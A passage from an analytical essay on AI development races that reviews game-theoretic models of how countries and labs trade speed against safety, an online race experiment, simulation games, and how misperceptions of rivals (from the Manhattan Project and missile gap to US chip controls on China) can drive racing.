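Some of the model's simplifications affect how much confidence a country needs but not the threshold. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a danger of 20% rises from 44% to 62%, so fear of losing makes agreement harder though it does not change the game. Unequal chances also affect the confidence needed. A country with an 80% chance of winning the race would need 56%, while its weaker rival would need only 24%, because a likely loser gives up less by staying out. At dangers below about 6%, the stronger country would rather race than have both sides hold back, which is deadlock on its side.

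The essay makes a more important assumption, that the first superintelligence will stop any later one from changing the outcome. Under this assumption, a second builder adds nothing to the danger. If instead each system carries its own separate risk q of causing a catastrophe, building in response to a rival adds to the danger. With D = 9W, it becomes a mistake once q exceeds W/D, or about 11%. Above that level, the game is called harmony, and each side should hold back whatever the other does. The game would be a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and 11%. The two risks would probably overlap, because labs use similar methods and may make the same mistakes, and that would widen the range. Still, the need for assurance comes largely from the assumption that any catastrophe would come from the first system.

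The size of the prize and the danger may also be linked, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues list among the limitations of their model. An AI that could overpower every rival state would presumably be harder to control than a weaker one, so people who expect the largest prize from racing should also expect the most danger.

#### Playing more than once

Developers make choices repeatedly, and a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model reflects this by letting the two countries collect returns from ordinary AI in each round until one of them develops AGI. This can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, if careful development earns more in the meantime. In the example above with a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, careful development needs to earn only about 0.7 more per round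 to outweigh that gain, but if the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 6 more. An agreement would therefore be easier to reach while AGI still looks distant. However, it is doubtful that careful development does earn more, since the company with the better model usually gets the customers.

Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats. This works best when AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the threat can then deter cheating as long as each country does better per round under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. When AGI could arrive soon, the advantage of being first and the immediate gain from cheating can still outweigh the threat. The threat also fails to deter cheating if a country can cheat and get AGI before anyone notices.

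In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose their speed continuously rather than in rounds. Each can see the other's progress, and safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves, as in a stag hunt. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company can pause and rely on its rival's wish to avoid the disaster.

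This result is more hopeful than that of the one-shot model, in which a company's best response to a rival that builds is always to build too. The result depends on each company seeing what the other is doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let companies hide new capabilities before deploying them, a cheater could build a larger lead before its rival reacted, and pacing became harder to sustain.

#### When the rival is sure to build

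Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that models like the RAND one describe the situation before a race begins. Once it is under way, each side assumes the other is building AGI and chooses only whether to deploy first or second. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so it doesn't affect that choice, and making it ten times worse would deter neither side.

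The cancellation is correct and already appears in the table above, where both cells in the right-hand column contain −qD. Tan describes the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, with p at zero. Whether the good equilibrium is still available depends on whether the rival could still stop, and Tan assumes that it will not. That assumption may hold in the last weeks before a deployment, but it is less convincing for 2026, when the system does not yet exist and building it will take many more decisions.

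Tan also considers a developer who believes its own safety work is better than its rival's. This belief gives the developer an extra reason to be first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium" and which grows with the size of the catastrophe. In a stag hunt, the same belief means the developer needs more assurance that its rival will cooperate. If a government puts the danger at 20% when it wins and 40% when its rival wins, it needs to be 62% confident of cooperation instead of 44%, the same as if losing were three times as bad.

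#### Leaders who see different games

The two sides may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose both put the danger at 20%, but one leader considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good and the other only twice as bad. The second leader's threshold is 33%, so he would build even if he were certain the first was holding back. The first leader can work this out and will build too. Any agreement has to satisfy whichever side fears catastrophe less, or include penalties large enough to deter that side from building.

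One reader of the philosophy teacher's essay pointed out that a leader's personal stakes can differ from a country's. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, and who will otherwise die before it arrives, may value winning far more than a government would. The teacher thought this was more likely to influence company heads than government officials.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

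In all of these models, a country can have selfish reasons for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses one of them to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

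In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A win by a racing country carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a country that pauses puts safety first and would win without that risk. The choices depend mainly on C, the cost of catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make racing the only equilibrium when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, which they call the "trust" world. Above 8.9 each country pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to a country's chance of winning.

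An uneven race can produce a fourth result, "subversion". If the frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both pause, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it. In the simpler model, by contrast, the weaker side needed less assurance. The results differ because restraint in the simpler model means that nobody builds and nobody wins, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model someone still wins after both pause, so a laggard that pauses will probably lose, though safely. China, with perhaps a seventh of the American computing power, would have good reason to prefer an agreement that stops both countries to one that only makes both more careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, avoid this problem by assigning both countries the same payoffs, with 5 for mutual restraint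 and 3 for racing alone, which produces an ordinary stag hunt.

The 15% figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The model is a single-round game in which the race ends with the first superintelligence, so it shares the weaknesses of the simpler model. It still shows that restraint can be selfishly rational over a wide range of assumptions, which refutes the claim that racing is always in a competitor's interest.

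The researchers concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think it is growing because people are taking the danger more seriously. As evidence, they cite open letters from scientists, polls of Americans, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and President Biden's order on AI safety from the same year. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Xi Jinping has since mentioned loss of control in a speech, but neither the signature nor the speech shows how much of a lead, or how large a chance of one, Xi would give up to avoid losing control of AI.

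## How competition changes the effort put into safety

The games in the previous section gave each side a choice between holding back and building. A developer that decides to build must still choose how much time and compute to spend on safety. If precautions slow it down, a close rival gives it a reason to take fewer. Since 2013, several groups of economists and political scientists have modelled this choice. Those whose models include hostility between competitors agree that it adds to the danger. They disagree about whether competitors should know more about each other, and about whether a close race is worse than a lopsided one.

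### A model of cutting corners

Much of the later work starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so reducing safety raises its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Only the winner's precautions affect this probability.

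Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team leads the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d, so winning is worth at most about s − d to the runner-up. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader wins, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. It therefore stays behind as long as

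(1 − e)s ≥ s − d

which is the same as s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing first place, so it chooses

s = d/e

or complete safety if d/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level of just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for staying behind, so it would lower its safety level and win. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would have the same effect. The runner-up never wins in this model, and it makes disaster more likely only because the leader has to guard against being overtaken.

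When two teams are exactly even, the formula gives a safety level of 0, which means certain disaster. It is hard to believe anyone would knowingly race on those terms. The result comes from assuming that the highest score always wins, so even the smallest cut in safety can decide the race.

Sharing the prize is one way to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to donate part of its winnings to good causes if it comes first. If the teams value those donations as much as their own profits, a promise to give away half has the same effect as halving enmity, which in the example would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. If they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the chance would fall only to 36%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts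 and keep the money. The idea also suits companies better than governments, because military power is harder to donate than profit.

### More teams, and what they know

Adding teams makes the race closer. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The average gap between the top two teams is then a third of µ when two teams compete and a sixth when five do. When µ is high, talent and resources mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer safety precautions.

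The effect of more teams is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With n teams, all choose the same level of safety, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning is worth es more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by esx/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by x if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The two effects are equal when s = µ/(en). Safety falls as teams are added because only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, and each team is less likely to be the winner.

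Armstrong and colleagues also solve a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give for two levels of enmity.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% | 72% |
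| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

In every column of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own progress nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues note that AI research was close to this situation when they wrote, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That is much less true in 2026, when outsiders score each new model within weeks. The practical question now is whether teams that know their own progress should also know their rivals', and the results in the table are mixed. With two teams, knowing the rival's progress raises the risk from 33% to 42% in one case and lowers it from 56% to 42% in the other.

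A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. If µ is high, it is more likely that two teams are close than that all of them are weak, so openness does more harm than good.

When capabilities are private, extra teams sometimes reduce the danger because they make it less likely that the winner is weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. In most other cases, adding teams increases the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

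### When a lead does not guarantee victory

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the highest score (capability minus safety) always wins. They add decisiveness, which measures how much a lead improves the chance of winning. If one of two states leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is 52% when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99.8% when it is 60. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

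More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and reduce safety to get ahead. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. When luck matters, it is less harmful for both sides to know that the race is close, because neither gains much by giving up a little safety.

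Their historical examples fit this pattern only loosely. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on a bomb that now looked feasible. Calculations suggested that the explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but some physicists were still worried that it might when the United States went ahead with the first test in 1945. The United States hurried partly because it feared a German bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

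Secrecy also sped up the building of long-range missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them by 1959. The United States learned of its mistake in 1961, when it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, however, started a race by revealing how far the Soviet Union had got. The missile and satellite cases show that information can change how fast governments build, but they are not evidence about precautions, because only the atomic bomb involved an obvious choice to accept a shared danger.

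Being ahead in AI does not look very decisive at present, since the companies in second and third place still have customers and can take the lead a few months later. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a small lead could matter much more. In that case, openness might be helpful in 2026 but harmful near the end of a race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then has less control over the total danger, so it has less reason to be careful. If the two states' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own or the other's capability, each may reduce its safety by up to half. Extra danger from a second builder gives a country a stronger reason not to build, as described in the previous section, but it also gives a country that builds anyway a reason to take less care.

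### When safer technology invites more risk

Safety research can also make developers willing to deploy more dangerous systems. Suppose a government can deploy a modest military AI system with a 2% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance, and it chooses the modest one. Researchers then halve the danger of the powerful system. If a 10% chance of disaster is low enough for the government to switch, safety research has raised the risk from 2% to 10%. If further research cut that risk to 1%, everyone would be safer than at the start.

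*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds this effect, which it calls risk compensation, in a model of two states whose technical knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy a more capable and more dangerous version. Safety improvements can backfire while states still avoid the most dangerous versions. These improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states already use those versions or need little encouragement to do so.

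This is a reason to ask what developers will do with safety advances, but not to stop making them. In the model, further improvements always help once the technology is safe enough, though nobody knows how safe AI would have to be to reach that point.

In the same model, a larger lead does not always make everyone safer. A laggard that is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners, so it waits. A laggard that is fairly capable but still behind may, if it is hostile enough, decide that a gamble is its only chance, and this may push the leader to take more risks too. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. If enmity is only moderate, the laggard does not gamble, and the danger rises if it catches up.

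Chinese labs are months behind American ones and have much less compute, so they seem to fit the description of a capable laggard. The model doesn't measure gaps in months, so we can't use it to judge whether a gap of three to seven months is small enough to tempt them to take more risks. The model suggests that widening the American lead could make China more reckless before it made China give up.

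### The number of companies and their resources

Labs divide limited money, compute and staff between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models industries with the same total resources but different numbers of firms. With more firms, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

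Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which the danger is so great that the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative for a firm. The firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a firm that stays out will still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, extra resources make AGI safer because the prize is valuable enough that firms spend some of the resources on protecting it, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. Limits on compute could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms. Only three American companies share the lead in AI, but the model does not give a value for the critical number, so it cannot be used to determine whether three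 is above or below it.

It is less clear how much one careful company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and a cautious government project could have a similar effect. But in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), rivals slow down only part of the way when one lab restrains itself, so most of the benefit comes from a rule that binds every lab.

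Gan estimates the length and risk of the final stage of AI development, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe. The labs don't choose the slower pace on their own because each wants to win the commercial prize and takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates, since the other two bear the rest.

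In Gan's racing case, each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research. If every lab had to spend 25% but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Most of the benefit of the common rule comes from slowing down, which gives safety research time to accumulate before the most capable systems arrive. An agreement that covers safety spending or audits but not speed would therefore miss most of the benefit Gan expects.

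These figures illustrate a hypothetical scenario rather than a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe as assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose a strength for the commercial contest that would make labs spend half their compute on capability research. The model can show how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, winning the prize explains between a fifth and over two-thirds of the difference between racing and coordination, depending on which force one removes first.

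Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab would have a lead, and the labs would slow to the coordinated pace. This seems to contradict the earlier formula s = d/e, in which having no lead makes disaster certain. The results differ because level teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can still get ahead by cutting safety, whereas labs that publish everything immediately cannot get ahead at all. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so publication would remove only some of the temptation to race.

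### Progress that rivals cannot see

All of the models in which openness can be harmful are about knowledge of how capable a rival is. But knowing what a rival is doing can support restraint.

In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a longer delay between building and deploying a model lets a cheater build a larger lead. Suppose a company doing safety research advances at half the speed of one that is racing, and companies deploy new models six months after building them. By the time the rival notices, the cheater has a lead worth three months of full-speed progress, and it keeps that lead when both start racing.

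At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can last only if the delay before a company reacts to a rival's cheating is below some limit, while at high levels it can last whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. A rival could then react immediately, so a company would no longer benefit from cheating.

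In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms choose when to stop development permanently, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop at a bounded level of technology. If news travels very slowly, it can be rational for both to continue forever, which makes disaster certain. With faster news, both eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped.

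Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop together. It helps a firm that wants to stop first and be followed, but it also makes waiting less harmful to a firm that wants to stop second. If each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational enough ever to stop, shortening the delay in this news can first make an agreement to stop together fail, then make it workable again once the delay is very short.

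The two findings on information can both be right. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once. Knowing about a rival can lead a team to choose a lower level, but the team cannot use that knowledge to reward or punish the rival's behaviour. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time. Ideally, monitoring would show whether a developer was keeping its promises without revealing exactly how close the race was. That may not be possible, because evidence that a developer has not sped up often also shows how far it has got.

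### An experiment with companies on paper

People may not calculate as carefully as the competitors in these models, so other models assume that competitors copy whatever has worked for others. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) model a race in which unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything in an accident. If they move 1.5 times as fast and a large prize is within reach, unsafe development spreads when the chance of an accident is between 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off with safe development. Above that range, safe development spreads by itself, and below it, unsafe development is better for everyone in the race. The problem shrinks when a few developers have many more connections than the rest, which suggests that regulators could concentrate on those few.

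In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a related game in pairs. Each player ran a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

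A player who won or tied could then lose all their earnings. The chance was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time would have a 30% chance of losing everything.

The data supported neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by choices among gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group later.

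Players may not have been ignoring the risk. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe earns 59, including half of the prize. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and earns about 110. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, choosing Unsafe once carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so it earns about 99 on average. Choosing Unsafe once was a good bet in every group, which may partly explain why raising the maximum risk made so little difference.

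The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people tended to copy their opponents. In a level race, players who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

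The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe in the next. This effect was not statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.113) and only just significant in another that accounted for the player's first choice (p = 0.048). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

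Even the stronger pattern does not prove that one player's recklessness caused the other's, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment could not compare behaviour with and without competition.

The risk in this experiment was also private, so a player who lost the race was unaffected by the winner's accident. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an accident ruins the loser too. It is not obvious how sharing the risk would change behaviour. Some people might take more care if they could ruin a stranger as well as themselves, while others might take less because being careful would no longer protect them from their opponent. Online participants playing for small sums are also in a very different position from the head of an AI company or a government, so I would conclude only that unsafe behaviour can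 spread by reciprocation.

### Simulation games

Role play puts people in a richer situation than any of these models. *Intelligence Rising*, first developed in 2018, is a strategy game about how AI development might unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. Its evidence comes from the people who ran the games, who described what they had learned and how their own views about the future of AI had changed.

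A game of this kind can bring out moves and misunderstandings that a modeller would not have thought to include. Competitors in the formal models choose a safety level or a speed from a fixed range, while players in a game can also make a threat, propose a merger, misread an offer or break a promise, and the others have to respond without knowing the payoffs. Playing may also give officials some sense of how quickly their options narrow in such a situation.

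Role play is much worse at showing how likely any of this is. The designers decide how fast AI advances and how dangerous it is, so a game that often ends in disaster may only reflect the rules. Forty-three games with similar rules are not 43 independent observations of the world, and players don't face the real consequences of losing a war. The facilitators' recollections are also selective, since people tend to remember the most dramatic games and the ones that fit what they already believed.

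## Risk perception: what each side believes about the danger and the rival

Formal models usually assume that competitors know how dangerous the technology is and how much each side values each outcome, but governments have to guess. Four of a government's beliefs matter most in an AI race: how dangerous the technology is, how capable the rival is, what the rival intends, and what the rival believes about that government. An error in any of these can start a race that neither side wanted.

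### What each error does

In the stag hunt described earlier, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and the true danger is 20%, so both sides would do best to hold back together. A government that puts the danger at 5% will build even if it is certain that its rival is holding back. A government that puts it at 60% overestimates the danger and will hold back if it sees even a 7% chance that its rival will too, so it may well end up holding back alone.

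Fear of the rival can also change how much danger a government will accept. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Officials who have accepted such a risk also have a motive to believe that it is low.

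A government that overestimates a rival's capability hurries and takes fewer precautions, but underestimating it can be worse in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of it are imprecise, so two governments could each conclude that they would win a war. One might also be relying on weapons that the other had secretly sabotaged through a cyberattack.

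A government that wrongly believes a cautious rival is racing loses a chance to reach an agreement. If it makes the opposite mistake, it holds back while the rival builds, which is the outcome it fears most.

The fourth belief, what each side thinks its rival expects it to do, is the easiest to overlook, because governments know their own intentions and tend to assume that everyone else does too. Suppose that A wants mutual restraint and knows that B does too. If A thinks that B expects A to build, then A should expect B to build in self-defence, and A will build first. The two can still race even when both are right about the danger, each other's capability and what the other would prefer.

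### Two rivals that American leaders misjudged

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

In 1942 the German army and then the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany kept only a small reactor programme. That summer the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which eventually employed more than 100,000 people. American leaders did not learn of the German decision until November 1944, when an intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were far from building a bomb.

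The Manhattan Project continued after the discovery that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. By then the project had a budget, a staff and other possible uses, against Japan and in dealing with the Soviet Union. Starting the project may still have been the right decision, since even a small chance of Hitler alone having the bomb was intolerable. But a government that starts racing because of a mistaken belief may not stop when it learns the truth.

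The missile gap had a different cause. The United States expected hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles and eventually found four. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting, after the launch of Sputnik in 1957, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In fact, the first Soviet long-range missile was so slow and costly to prepare for launch that the military deployed only a handful.

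American analysts made things worse by estimating how many missiles Soviet factories could build rather than how many they had built. Spy planes photographed only part of the country and found few missiles, and the US Air Force argued that the rest must be elsewhere. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960. Satellite photographs later disproved it, and a September 1961 intelligence estimate cut the Soviet total to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

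Kennedy went ahead with a large build-up anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 his administration also announced that the United States was far ahead. Many historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, where they could reach American cities without the long-range missiles he lacked. Khrushchev's efforts to make the Americans overestimate him had led them to build a larger arsenal. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could have the same effect on a foreign government.

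### The security dilemma and the spiral

Khrushchev was bluffing, but states can frighten each other without deception. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950, and his fellow political scientist Robert Jervis explained how it becomes a spiral in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). One state arms because it feels unsafe. Its neighbour sees the weapons but not the fear behind them, and arms too. The first state believes its own peaceful intentions are obvious, so it concludes that the neighbour is hostile and arms further. Richardson had already suspected that states mistake defensiveness for aggression, and Jervis explained the psychology behind the mistake.

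Jervis thought some conflicts fit the spiral model and others fit a deterrence model, in which the rival is an aggressor and takes concessions as weakness. The usual examples are Europe in 1914 for a spiral and Hitler in 1938 for an aggressor. Reassurance helps in a spiral but is dangerous against an aggressor, and the reverse is true of threats. A government therefore has to judge its rival's intentions before it can know which policy is safe.

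Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* argues that the dilemma's severity depends on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and whether attack or defence has the advantage. He measured that advantage partly by asking whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar spent on attacking forces. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

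| | Defence has the advantage | Offence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can tell defence from offence** | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone. Jervis called this "doubly stable". | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay. |
| **Others cannot tell** | States alarm each other, but all of them can still be fairly safe. | A state can protect itself only by threatening others. Jervis called this "doubly dangerous". |

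AI belongs in the bottom row. A model that can find software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for hackers to exploit. From outside, a data centre training a model for hospitals and factories looks much like one training a model for an army. Some measures, such as patching a country's power grid, are easier to recognise as defensive, but they are a small part of what the leading companies do.

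Choosing the column is harder. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them design biological weapons, and others disagree. Nobody has estimated how many dollars of defence would offset a dollar of AI-assisted attack. Jervis also asked whether striking first gives an advantage, and the equivalent question for AI is whether the first to develop advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage. AI belongs in the left column if knowledge keeps spreading within months and nuclear deterrents survive, and in the right column if a self-improving system could turn a short lead into a permanent one.

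Governments act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, even when those beliefs are wrong. Before 1914, European generals believed that attack had the advantage and planned to strike quickly. Only after the war started did they learn that machine guns and trenches favored the defender. Similarly, a government that expects an intelligence explosion has reason to behave as if the situation were doubly dangerous, even if AI progress later turns out to be gradual.

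### Chip controls as an ambiguous act

American limits on chip sales to China show how two governments can interpret the same act differently. The Commerce Department tightened the limits again on November 16, 2026, three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new restrictions extend to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

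On the day of the new restrictions, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, posted an essay presenting China's side of the argument. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) accused unnamed countries of treating all of AI as a security matter and of splitting the world's supply chains with repeated export controls. Qing blamed this for declining trust between the great powers and for the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment.

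The rule on remote access is especially easy to interpret in two ways. An American official sees it as closing a loophole, because a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips in China. A Chinese official may see it as a sign that Washington objects to Chinese AI as such, since rented chips abroad can power commercial products as well as military ones.

Beijing could also interpret the loosening of the controls in two ways, as a friendly gesture or as an attempt to keep China dependent. In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but second-tier chip. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts," according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, had argued that it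 was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry.

How much Beijing should infer from US chip controls depends on how likely a defensive government would be to impose them. Suppose Beijing starts with a 30% belief that Washington wants to dominate China and a 70% belief that Washington only wants to protect itself. Suppose also that a government seeking domination would restrict chips 90% of the time. If a frightened but defensive government would do so 80% of the time, the controls are weak evidence, and Beijing should raise its 30% only to 33%. But if Beijing assumes that a defensive government would do so just 20% of the time, its estimate rises to 66%.

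That difference can decide whether the two countries race. If Beijing expects a defensive Washington to hold back and a domineering one to build, its confidence in American restraint is 67% in the first case and 34% in the second. At a danger of 20%, holding back in the stag hunt requires 44% confidence. Beijing would therefore hold back in the first case and build in the second, solely because of how well it understood what a frightened government does. Washington can misread Chinese subsidies for chipmakers in the same way.

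Beijing's suspicion is partly accurate, however. Transformer describes how the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. It also cites reporting that administration officials judged every move by whether it kept China from building AGI first. Jervis's spiral model fits best when both sides want only to be safe. American officials also wanted to stay ahead, and many of them thought the country had to stay ahead to be safe.

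### Is China racing to superintelligence?

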